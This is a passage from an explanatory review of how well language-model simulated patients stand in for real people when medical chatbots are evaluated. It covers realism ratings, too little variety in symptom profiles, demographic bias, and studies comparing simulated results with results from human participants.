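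We can learn little about real patients from this. Volunteers who have to type can't use their voices, facial expressions or pauses, which are much of what a standardized patient offers. A program can also score higher than an actor on "believable emotion" by being more expressive than most patients.

Wang and colleagues relied on clinicians' memories of real patients to judge realism. Twenty mental health practitioners tried Patient-Ψ and plain GPT-4 given a general description of depression or anxiety, and rated Patient-Ψ more realistic by an average of 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2. One said that a session with plain GPT-4 felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". The practitioners could probably tell the systems apart, because only Patient-Ψ offered the styles and showed the cognitive model afterwards. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect a preference for the better teaching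 tool.

Their comments also showed that accuracy and realism can conflict. One practitioner wanted the patient to name its emotions more often, which would have conveyed the cognitive model more clearly. Another, who worked with people from prisons, said those people tended not to use feeling words at all.

Developers would like to use a language model for this judging because it costs little. But when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the conversations, it reversed the practitioners' ranking and gave its highest scores to plain GPT-4. In Cook and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo rated the dialogues 5.6 out of 6 for being humanlike, while physicians rated them 4.6. Perhaps models that make simulated patients too neat also rate neat patients as more realistic.

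Benchmarks for medical AI often rely on a small audit by doctors. For GPAgentBench-2K, two senior physicians read 32 complete dialogues. They judged 96.9 percent of the simulated patient's turns consistent with the case record and 93.8 percent plausible for a real patient. The simulated patient kept to its persona in 87.5 percent of dialogues. These are good results, but if 93.8 percent of turns are plausible and the failures are independent, only about 53 percent of ten-turn conversations will be plausible throughout. That share will be higher if the failures cluster in a few dialogues.

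Physicians don't always agree when they judge simulated patients. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from two simulators in 41 dialogues. They preferred the newer simulator in 46 percent of cases and the older one in 24 percent, but their agreement scored only 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.48 on cases where they felt able to make a definite judgement. The paper attributes the disagreement to the limits of each doctor's specialty.

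Patients may judge realism differently from clinicians. *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations* (Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2025) asked three paediatricians and three patient volunteers to judge four conversations. The volunteers found the simulated patient authentic in 10 of 12 ratings, and the paediatricians in 6 of 12. With so few judges, it is hard to know whether the volunteers were more lenient or knew better how patients talk. *MATRIX* (2025), a framework for safety-testing medical chatbots, also included patients and members of the public, who checked its simulated patient in a workshop, but most of these studies asked only clinicians or students.

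### What gives them away

In Cook and colleagues' study, three physician co-authors each rated the same 60 conversations and noted what was wrong with them. Their 180 ratings of overall authenticity averaged 4.7 out of 6, but they also found many faults.

| Fault noted | All ratings | Cough | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy, or odd choice of words | 52% | 48% | 56% |
| Too agreeable | 31% | 23% | 39% |
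| Repeated the question in the answer | 26% | 34% | 18% |
| Too easily convinced by the clinician | 19% | 13% | 26% |
| Not offended or confused by poor care | 18% | 13% | 22% |
| Volunteered too much | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Started playing the doctor | 3% | 7% | 0% |

The patient was too compliant more often in the diabetes cases, which involved choosing a treatment, than in the cough cases, which involved finding a diagnosis. A patient has more to resist when the doctor is proposing a new drug. The figure for poor care may also be too low, because a clinician deliberately played a weak student in only 16 of the 60 conversations. But the patient didn't always give way, since raters praised it in 59 percent of ratings for expressing a clear preference or challenging a recommendation.

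These were old models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, and the three physicians agreed only weakly. But other studies describe similar faults. Saggar and colleagues also used GPT-3.5. Their simulated teenager gave a full account of harming herself after one gentle question, when the assessors expected her to hesitate. The clinicians also found the patients too easy to persuade.

Newer models behave in some of the same ways. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the doctors' questions from some of the acted interviews used in the Texas study. The human players used about 13 words per turn. Two models came close, but several used between 36 and 41, and one used 90. All ten used fewer words like "oh" and "um" than the humans did. Their answers also stayed closer in meaning to the questions than the humans' answers did.

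Better construction can remove much of this. Mohammadi and colleagues compared their simulated patients, built on GPT-5.6 Terra, with a simple version in which the same model received only the raw case and an instruction to play the patient. Psychology experts interviewed both versions of 30 cases. They flagged excessive disclosure in 11 interviews with the simple version and 3 with the version that had disclosure levels and a fuller profile. Artificial expression fell from 12 interviews to 2. Because the versions differed in several ways, the study can't show how much the disclosure levels contributed. It does show that a much newer model still overshares when its instructions are crude.

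### What a realism test can establish

A realism test can show that a transcript could have come from a real patient. This is useful for detecting simulated patients that talk like therapists or suddenly start giving medical advice.

A simulator can also fail a realism test for reasons that don't matter. The hint that helped the Texas students was largely about style, and leaving out filler words like "um" doesn't affect whether a student remembers to ask about allergies. It matters much more if a simulated patient is too easily convinced, but this is hard to spot in a single transcript because some real patients are easily convinced.

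For the same reason, a realism test can't show that a set of simulated patients resembles the population. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with chest pain play it down, but every simulated patient describes it clearly, as the other 70 would. A grader would have no reason to object to any of the simulated patients, yet testing a chatbot on them would leave out the people it was most likely to misjudge.

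The test also cannot show how people will respond to something new. Suppose a developer rewrites a chatbot's advice to persuade more people with chest pain to call an ambulance. The simulated Teresa reads the new message and agrees to call. Her reply is realistic, since plenty of people would say the same. But the developer needs to know whether 20 or 80 percent of real users would call, and if simulated patients agree too easily, the figure will be too high. A weak message might also look as good as a strong one. To rely on the simulated results, the developer would need criterion validity, meaning that results with simulated patients agree with results from real people on the same question. Checking this requires showing the old and new messages to real users and counting who calls.

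## Do language-model patients differ from one another as real patients do?

Language-model patients differ from one another much less than real patients do, and realism tests of single transcripts are unlikely to reveal this. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and too little diversity as the most common problems with simulated patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) provides the most thorough measurement, comparing 17 language models playing psychiatric patients with eight samples of real people.

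### Two patients with the same score

Much of the comparison relies on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire doctors use to screen for depression and judge its severity. Patients rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe, and 20 or more as severe.

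Two people can reach the same total with quite different symptoms. The four patients below are invented, and all of them score 18.

| Symptom | Real patient A | Real patient B | Simulated patient C | Simulated patient D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor concentration | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
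| Appetite problems | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Feeling worthless | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Slowed down or restless | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **18** | **18** | **18** |

The researchers measure the distance between two patients by adding up the gaps between their scores on each of the nine symptoms. A and B have the same score on three symptoms and are 3 points apart on each of the other six, so the distance between them is 18. C and D have identical scores, so the distance between them is 0. They define diversity as the average distance between two patients with the same total score. For patients with total t, this is the expected value of Σ|Xₖ − X′ₖ|, where X and X′ are the answers of two patients drawn at random from that group and k runs over the nine symptoms.

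Comparing patients with equal totals matters because a model could otherwise look varied just by simulating both mildly and severely ill patients. Trainees also need to meet patients who are equally ill in different ways. For example, B needs an urgent conversation about suicide, while A may need help with sleep.

Real pairs are usually closer together than A and B. The main human sample was 41,714 American adults from NHANES, a national health survey. Among those with totals between 15 and 24, the average distance between pairs was about 7.4 points. For the 17 models, the average ranged from 0.8 to 2.4 points.

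### Why the answers converge

*The Average Patient* explains this partly with what it calls an information budget. Two simulated patients can answer differently only because their personas differ or because the model chooses its answers partly at random. We can measure both sources of variety in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A persona that specifies only one of four severities carries at most 2 bits, since two such questions are enough to identify the severity. Any further variety has to come from randomness.

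The models' answers for a given persona vary little. If all four options were equally likely, an answer would carry 2 bits of randomness. The models averaged between 0.29 and 0.73 bits per question, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, 0.29 bits per answer adds up to about 2.6 bits, which is equivalent to about six (2^2.6) equally likely answer sheets. The least predictable model had the equivalent of at most 97, while the same calculation for real people gives between 1,300 and 12,500.

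The average-patient hypothesis holds that a model given a condition and a severity answers each question at the level typical of that condition and severity. All nine PHQ-9 items are core symptoms of depression, so a simulated patient with mild depression should answer 1 to every item, one with moderate depression 2, and one with severe depression 3, for totals of 9, 18 and 27. Moderate depression means a total of 10 to 14, so the simulated moderate patient would score too high. Real people with moderate depression stay in that range partly because they lack some of the symptoms.

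The models' median totals were 12, 17 and 25, so the hypothesis works fairly well for moderate and severe depression but predicts too low a total for mild depression. It also correctly predicts that simulated patients will lack symptoms that are not typical of their condition. On a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, 76 percent of real people reported fainting spells, compared with 21 percent of simulated patients with the same totals.

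### How large the gap is

The researchers repeated the comparison on questionnaires about anxiety, trauma, obsessions, eating disorders and other problems. Where they had enough data to estimate the difference, real people were 1.5 to 11 times as varied as simulated patients with the same total scores. The smallest gaps were on a trauma questionnaire, and the largest was on the PHQ-9 for GPT-5.2, one of the newer models in the study.

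The simulated patients also reported nearly every symptom on most questionnaires. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, at least 99 percent of each model's patients reported all eight symptoms other than thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 47 to 60 percent of real people with the same totals.

One of the samples was clinical, which matters because psychiatric patients could be more alike than people answering a national survey. It consisted of 2,359 older adults in rural China who had joined a depression trial, and they were between 3 and 8 times as varied as the models. They were also less likely than the American survey respondents to report all nine symptoms at a given total (2.5 percent against 5 percent).

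Adding randomness to the models' answers would not solve the problem, because real symptoms come in patterns. For example, among real people with the same total symptom score, those who sleep badly are more likely to be tired. This link was weaker in all 17 models. When the researchers shifted the models' answers at random until they were as varied as real ones, the patterns became less realistic. On a scale where 1 means that symptoms go together exactly as in the full survey, the models' scores fell from between 0.13 and 0.61 to between 0.01 and 0.12. Real samples of the same size scored between 0.53 and 0.77.

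Standardized patients might not share the models' fault, because people who imitate a patient seem to leave some symptoms out. The evidence is one small study whose public data the researchers used. In it, 69 injured students and 39 uninjured students completed a questionnaire on 20 symptoms of trauma. The experimenters had told the uninjured students to fake an injury to get a tuition reduction. These students answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, the figure was at most 0.37.

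### What uniform patients do to a test

An AI tool that interviews patients and records their symptoms should identify which symptoms a patient lacks as well as which are present. A developer can't check whether it does if every test patient has every symptom.

*The Average Patient* shows that a useless tool can look as good as an accurate one when simulated patients vary too little in their symptoms. The tool it tested asks one fixed question about each PHQ-9 symptom and uses a language model to score the transcript. When the patients' symptoms were copied from real survey respondents, about 19 percent of the eight symptoms scored were absent on average. The tool correctly classified 96 to 98 percent of symptoms as present or absent, while a useless tool that reported every symptom as present would have scored 81 percent. When the patients were given only a severity label, they had almost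 every symptom, so the two tools would have looked equally good.

Uniform patients can also make a tool look worse than it is. The same tool put between 42 and 61 percent of the patients with real symptoms in the correct severity band, but only 20 to 26 percent of those with a severity label. The patients labelled mild, moderate or moderately severe described symptoms worse than their label, and the tool rated nearly all of them above that label. A developer who trusted the labels might adjust the tool to underrate real patients.

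The researchers also trained a simple statistical model on simulated patients to predict thoughts of death or self-harm from the other eight answers. Among real people scoring 15 to 19 on those eight items, it predicted that 73 percent would have such thoughts, but 38.5 percent did. Among those scoring 5 to 9, it predicted 0.4 percent, but 6.3 percent did. The second error is more worrying because a clinic using the model would overlook people who have these thoughts. Recalibrating the model with answers from 1,000 real respondents removed most of the error, but a developer with that much real data may have little need for simulated patients.

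### What helps

One remedy is to give the model more information. The table shows the median and range of the PHQ-9 results across seven models. Real respondents with the same totals would score 100 percent.

| What the model received | Variation, as a share of real variation |
|---|---|
| One line naming a severity | 16% (9–29) |
| The same, plus a biography | 23% (17–29) |
| The same, plus a reminder that people differ | 29% (26–44) |
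| A target total in place of the severity | 35% (27–51) |
| One of 400 counselling intake forms | 39% (33–42) |
| One of 12 detailed personas written with psychologists | 41% (32–50) |
| Five real people's answer sheets as examples | 48% (31–57) |

Biographies do little to make simulated patients differ, partly because the information in them counts only if it affects the answers. The 400 intake forms carry up to 8.6 bits of information, enough for every client to answer differently, but only 43 to 68 percent of the answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97 to 98 percent for real people. A model given a divorce and a job in accounting still has to infer which symptoms this particular person lacks, and it mostly falls back on the typical ones.

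Larger models did not produce more varied patients. In the GPT-4.1 family, the average distance between patients was 2.3 points for the smallest model and 0.9 for the largest. Letting models reason before answering mainly improved the total scores. GPT-5-mini put 52 percent of its patients in the right severity band without reasoning and at least 98 percent with it, but its diversity rose only from 1.3 to between 1.5 and 2.2. None of the 52 combinations of model and prompt produced more than 57 percent of the variation found among real patients.

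The most effective remedy was to set each patient's symptoms in advance. The researchers gave a model a real survey respondent's nine answers as private background and told it never to recite them as a list. In interviews, these simulated patients showed between half and two thirds of the variation in the original answers. Some variation was lost because the models made mild symptoms sound worse. When the assigned answer for a symptom was "several days", human raters scored the symptom higher 75 percent of the time.

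This solution is practical. A developer who cannot use real records could draw symptoms from a statistical model fitted to them, which worked nearly as well in the interviews, though such a model loses some of the patterns in which symptoms occur together. The solution is also limited to what somebody has measured. A symptom profile doesn't determine whether a patient is evasive, angry or keen to please, so developers would need data on those traits as well.

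### From questionnaires to conversations

Simulated patients normally talk rather than fill in questionnaires, so the interviews are more direct evidence. However, the interviews followed a fixed script, and language models did most of the scoring. Five graduate students without clinical training checked 64 transcripts, including 14 from patients given only a severity label, and they also found all eight symptoms in every one of the 14. The researchers took the intake forms and detailed personas from published simulators but left out the software that normally runs the conversation. That software might have produced more variety.

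Another limit is that the 17 models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the strongest models available when the paper appeared in November 2026. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that newer models have solved the problem. It tested 37 models released up to mid-2026 on Lithuanian questionnaires about work, and also found that their answers were too consistent and varied too little. A simple statistical model that didn't use a language model matched the distribution, correlations and reliability of the human answers better than any of the 37. It simulated employees, though, so its evidence about patients is indirect.

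*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with depression to human dialogues at three levels: the single message, the course of a conversation, and the whole group of patients. The simulated patients came from two published simulators for training counsellors, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, each run with seven language models. A language model played the therapist in the simulated conversations.

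The simulated patients' messages were far too long, averaging between 64 and 319 words depending on the system, compared with about 18 for real people. Words linked to depression, such as "always" and "never", appeared in more of the simulated messages but made up a smaller share of the text.

The simulated patients also recovered too fast. Hoang and colleagues classified each message by whether the speaker was stuck on a problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing real change. At each of the first 16 turns, more than 40 percent of the human speakers were still stuck. Most simulated patients were no longer stuck by about the third turn, and their mood began to turn positive by the fourth. At any turn, 30 to 50 percent of the human speakers were emotionally neutral, whereas the simulated patients almost always expressed a clear feeling.

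People differed widely in how repetitive their vocabulary was, while nearly all the simulators stayed within a narrow range. The simulators' emotions also changed in similar ways. A trainee who practised on them could come to expect patients to improve after a few sympathetic replies, and might think something had gone wrong when a real patient did not.

This comparison has weaknesses too. The human dialogues were acted or crowd-sourced, not taken from real therapy sessions. The quick recoveries may also be partly due to the therapist, which was itself a language model and may steer every patient towards a solution. Hoang and colleagues got the same results with a different therapist model, but that doesn't show how the patients would have behaved with a human therapist.

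Twenty mental health professionals then read pairs of simulated conversations and chose the more realistic one in each pair. Their majority choice agreed with the benchmark's ranking 92 percent of the time, though the researchers only compared systems at least four places apart in a ranking of 14.

The design of the simulator and the choice of language model appear to matter about equally in Hoang and colleagues' scores, although they conclude that design matters more. On a scale of 0 to 100, switching between the two designs changed a model's score by about 8 points on average, and so did switching between two models within the same design. The scores do support their finding that bigger models are not reliably better, since the top-ranked system used one of the smallest.

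### Who the simulated patients are

A simulated cohort can have an unrealistic demographic mix even before its patients are given any symptoms. *Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts* (2025) reports prompting two older OpenAI models to generate 250 British patients each, without specifying age, sex or ethnicity. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56. One cohort was 65 percent male and the other 93 percent. The researchers inferred sex from names, and the second model used only nine different full names for its 250 patients, so the 93 percent figure depends heavily on a few repeated names.

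A teacher can fix this by specifying each patient's age, sex and ethnicity, but the model may then make other errors in portraying people from each group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which studied simulated people in general, found that descriptions of Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were less varied than those of other groups and relied more on stock words.

The best evidence on simulated patients comes from an audit of their depression scores. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) specified 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. He had four inexpensive models complete the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on death and self-harm, and compared the 28,800 results with data from NHANES, a US national health survey. The patients looked sensible individually. Of those with high scores, 97 percent reported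 frequent low mood or loss of interest, as high scorers should.

The simulated patients scored too high for depression in every group that Keough could compare with real data, by 2.8 to 5.5 points out of 24. Excluding transgender personas, for whom there was no comparison, 18 percent reached the usual threshold for depression, compared with 7.5 percent of real adults. But none of these 14,400 results was in the severe range, which includes about one real adult in 170. A test of a screening tool on these personas would therefore include too many depressed people and no severe cases.

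Part of the excess may come from the comparison with NHANES, which mostly used interviewers, because people may admit to more symptoms when they answer privately. People who see a doctor are also more depressed than the general public, and Keough estimates that roughly half of the excess remains when compared with primary-care patients. The differences between groups are more reliable, because an error that raises every group's score equally cancels out.

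| Difference in average score | Real adults | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low income minus high income | +3.3 | +4.8 |

The simulated Black–White and Hispanic–White differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The real differences are also small and would not matter in assessing one patient, but researchers studying health inequality would be looking for differences of this kind. If they used simulated patients, they could wrongly report that there were none. By contrast, the models exaggerated the income gap. The real gap of 3.3 is adjusted for Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, because the low-income personas were on it. Without that adjustment, the real gap is 2.0 and the exaggeration looks worse.

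Keough also ran each prompt 30 times. Two runs of the same prompt gave different severity categories about a third of the time, and one pair in five fell on opposite sides of the threshold for depression. The scores typically differed by less than 2 points, but many patients were close to a boundary. This variation between runs of the same patient doesn't make up for the missing variation between patients. A developer who runs each patient only once may also record a result that a second run would contradict.

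The size of the error for transgender patients is unknown. The models gave transgender women an average score 2.7 points higher than other women, and transgender men 3.4 points higher than other men. The increase ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 6.2 in another, so the models cannot all be right. A 2022 US government survey asked about both depression and gender identity, but the government has released no file containing both sets of answers.

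## Do tests with simulated patients predict what happens with real people?

In the most direct test so far, tests with simulated patients did not predict what happened with real people. Researchers at Oxford gave the same medical problems and the same chatbots to 1,298 people and then to simulated patients. The simulated patients did better on average, and their results poorly predicted which problems people would find hard. The study has real weaknesses, and it doesn't rule out using simulated patients to find faults in a chatbot without estimating how common those faults are.

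### Running the same evaluation twice

A developer measures criterion validity by running an evaluation twice, once with simulated patients and once with people. The chatbot, the medical problems and the scoring stay the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from who is playing the patient.

Results from simulated patients can agree with results from real people in more than one way. In an example with invented numbers, a health service is choosing between three chatbots, each scored by the share of users who end up seeking the right level of care.

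| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Simulator 1 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Simulator 2 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

Simulator 1 greatly overestimates how well the chatbots perform but ranks them correctly, so the health service could use it to pick C, though not to decide whether C is good enough to release. Simulator 2 gets their average performance exactly right but ranks the worst of the three first, so relying on it would lead the service to buy that one.

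A simulator should also match how failures are spread across users and medical problems, because the same overall success rate can have different causes. Suppose 60 percent of real users succeed with chatbot C because only six in ten describe their symptoms well enough. A simulator that always succeeds on six medical problems and always fails on four others would also score 60 percent. A developer relying on this simulator would work on those four problems, when the actual trouble was how people talk to the chatbot.

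Results differ even between two groups of real people. A fair comparison therefore includes a second group of real people to measure how well one group predicts the other, and a simulator shouldn't have to predict better than that.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a bleed around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each scenario could plausibly indicate.

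The participants, all adults in the UK, read a scenario as though it were happening to them, then decided what to do and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each had help from a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

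When the researchers pasted in the whole scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than the control group. They chose the correct care about as often as the control group, and 43 percent of all responses on that question were correct.

Information was lost in both directions between users and the chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the chatbot needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Two people given the brain-bleed scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down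 in a dark room.

Users might not notice when a chatbot suggested a relevant condition. The chatbots mentioned one in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, roughly twice as often as users included one in their final answer. Each chatbot typically suggested about two conditions, most of them wrong, and left the user to choose.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot.

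| | Chatbot given the full scenario | People using a chatbot | Simulated patients using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |

When choosing the level of care, the simulated patients scored almost the same as the chatbots did alone, most likely because they passed on the important facts and took the advice. Some information was lost in naming conditions, but much less than with real people.

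The simulated patients' results differed from the human participants' more in spread than in average. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care. If each had an independent 43 percent chance of being right, the overall rate among the human participants, all ten would have been right or all ten wrong in about one combination in 260.

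This also means that the 300 conversations contain much less information than 300 independent ones would. Bean and colleagues give a margin of 5.6 percentage points on the 57.3 percent, which would be right if the conversations were independent. But the second to tenth repeats mostly gave the same result as the first. For estimating how simulated patients would do on other scenarios, the conversations count as 30 results at most, and with 30 the margin is about 18 points.

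Larger simulations have the same problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* describes a triage chatbot that picked the correct medical flowchart in about 84 percent of more than 30,000 simulated interactions. If the interactions were independent, chance could account for an error of less than half a percentage point in that figure. But the simulations could still all be wrong in the same direction. In Oxford, simulated patients did better than real people by at least 13 points on one measure and 26 on the other.

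### Did they struggle with the same problems?

A simulator with the wrong average score could still be useful if it scored lower on the same scenarios as people did. To check this, Bean and colleagues plotted people's score on each scenario against the simulated patients' score and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored 10 points higher on average. If the slope were 0, the simulated score wouldn't help predict the human one.

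| Chatbot | Slope for level of care | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for level of care slightly understate how well the simulation separated hard scenarios from easy ones, because nearly all the simulated scores were 0 or 100. Suppose people scored 30 percent on the hard scenarios and 70 percent on the easy ones, while the simulated patients scored 0 and 100. The simulation would have sorted the scenarios perfectly, but the slope would be only 0.4. The first column is therefore compatible with a simulator that can partly distinguish hard scenarios from easy ones.

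Exaggerated scores can't explain the second column, because they can flatten a slope but can't bring it down to zero. That result is weak because each line is based on only ten scenarios, and for Command R+ the true slope could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The fairest reading is that the experiment found no sign that simulated patients could predict which conditions people would miss, but was too small to rule out a moderate link.

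### Would a better simulator have passed?

The simulated patients in Oxford were crude. One short prompt told GPT-4o that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, should use everyday words, and must not invent symptoms. It included no personas and no rules about what to hold back. As the previous sections described, patients built like this tend to overshare and to resemble one another, which would produce scores of 0 and 100. Bean and colleagues adapted the prompt from CRAFT-MD, a published test for medical AI, and considered it the state of the art. Their result is therefore evidence against a method that developers were using, but not against every possible simulator.

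The chatbots were also old, since people took part between August and October 2024. A newer chatbot might ask better questions, which would help users who leave things out of their first message, and presumably the simulated patients too. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that real users would benefit as much.

A more serious objection is that the human participants were also acting. They received £2.25 each and didn't have the symptoms they described. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts without having to remember it from a text, and has a strong reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than the participants did. The study shows only how well simulated patients predict people who are pretending to be patients. But both worked from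 the same text, which should have made prediction easier, so a simulator that failed here would probably also fail with people who are actually ill.

The closest follow-ups come from customer service, where the τ-bench benchmark tests AI agents that change flight bookings or handle returns. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave the retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated how well the agent did with real people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They predicted results least accurately for speakers of Indian English and African American English, a difference that an average over all customers would hide.

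Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If simulated customers succeed on 20 percent of hard tasks where people succeed on 30, and on 80 percent of moderate tasks where people succeed on 70, both averages are 50 percent when the two kinds of task are equally common. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compared success rates within groups of similar difficulty. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used the same measure:

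error = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

Here s_b and h_b are the simulated and human success rates in difficulty group b, n_b is the number of tasks in the group, and N is the total number of tasks. In the example, the error is 0.10, although the averages match.

Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also rated the service too highly, which is a reason not to ask simulated patients whether they were satisfied. More capable models were not reliably better at standing in for people, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

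GPT-4o, which had also played the Oxford patients, scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style, while one batch of people scored 87.4 against another. Surprisingly, it still predicted how often people would succeed nearly as well as other people did, as measured by its error of 0.096, compared with 0.081 between batches of people. HumanLike-7B, a model its developers had trained to behave more like a person, had an error of 0.220. A test of how human a model sounds evidently doesn't measure how well it predicts human results.

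One plausible reason GPT-4o does so much better as a customer than as a patient is that the customer has less to do. In τ-bench, the customer says what she wants and the agent changes the booking. In the Oxford study, the user had to work out which symptoms mattered, choose between the chatbot's suggestions, and make the decision herself. If this explanation is right, simulated patients should be most trustworthy for tasks like moving an appointment, and least trustworthy for deciding whether to call an ambulance.

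### Finding a fault and counting it

Simulation is better justified when a developer uses it to look for faults. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a simulated patient, it could give the same advice to anyone who wrote the same thing. The developer then only has to show that some real person would write it.

*SIM-UT*, a test of three health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya, found a fault of this kind. The chatbots recognised an emergency at first, then withdrew their advice when the simulated user played down the symptoms without adding any new facts. One agreed with a pregnant woman that her bleeding was "not a problem". Another accepted that reduced movement of the baby at 32 weeks "can be normal". The problem appeared with general-purpose models and with one that Google had adapted for medicine. Some real patients play down their symptoms, but simulated users seldom do so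 by default, so *SIM-UT*'s developers had to write this behaviour into the scenarios. Some of the developers work for a company that sells such tests, but a hospital can judge the transcripts for itself.

Matos and colleagues changed how simulated patients talked but kept their illnesses the same. They used five personas to test how four language models judged urgency across 1,164 clinician-graded cases. They found that the way a patient communicated could significantly change a model's judgment, so two people with the same illness could get different advice about how quickly to see a doctor.

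Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, tested a program that interviews people with depression and suggests an antidepressant. They built the simulated patients' histories from American health records and numbered each medical fact. The simulator then rephrased each fact to suit the patient's health literacy. "Individual psychotherapy", for example, might become "talked to someone". The researchers could use the numbers to trace each phrase back to the original fact and check whether the program had interpreted it correctly.

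Over 500 conversations, the program's first guess at the medical concept was right 81.9 percent of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6 percent for those with limited health literacy. Its antidepressant recommendations were also worse for the second group. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a patient who "talked to someone" may have seen a therapist or a priest. But a good interviewer would ask which, so the developers could improve the program by having it ask too.

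What it doesn't give them is the number of real patients the program will misunderstand. For that they would need this sum over the different types of user:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of users of type i) × (failure rate for type i)

The simulation doesn't measure what share of real users have limited literacy, and the program's overall miss rate depends on that share. With the figures above, the program misses 52.4 percent of concepts from patients with limited literacy and 18.1 percent from proficient ones. If a tenth of its users have limited literacy and the rest are proficient, it will miss about 22 percent overall. If four in ten do, it will miss about 32 percent.

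The second term may be wrong as well. Human annotators could tell the simulated literacy levels apart fairly reliably, but that doesn't show that real people with limited literacy talk like the simulated ones. A language model might make them vaguer than they really are, and then the drop with real patients would be smaller. Shawon and colleagues leave the risk analysis for any particular deployment to future work.

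Testers often choose an unrealistic mix of cases on purpose, which is a good way to find faults. Patwardhan et al. (2026) tested a symptom checker from Verily Health on synthetic cases weighted towards particular levels of urgency, and found that it too often underrated how urgent problems were. A test with very few emergencies would probably have missed this fault. However, they warned that the results might not reflect real-world performance.

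The mix of cases in a test can greatly change the overall failure rate. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 51.6 percent of emergency scenarios. This is a serious fault, but if two in every hundred users had an emergency, it would affect about one user in a hundred, and fewer if people having a heart attack tend to call an ambulance first. Developers can learn these proportions only from real users. Matos and colleagues are better placed than most to do so because they could count how often each communication style occurs in the real conversations they analysed.

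### When an AI learns from simulated patients

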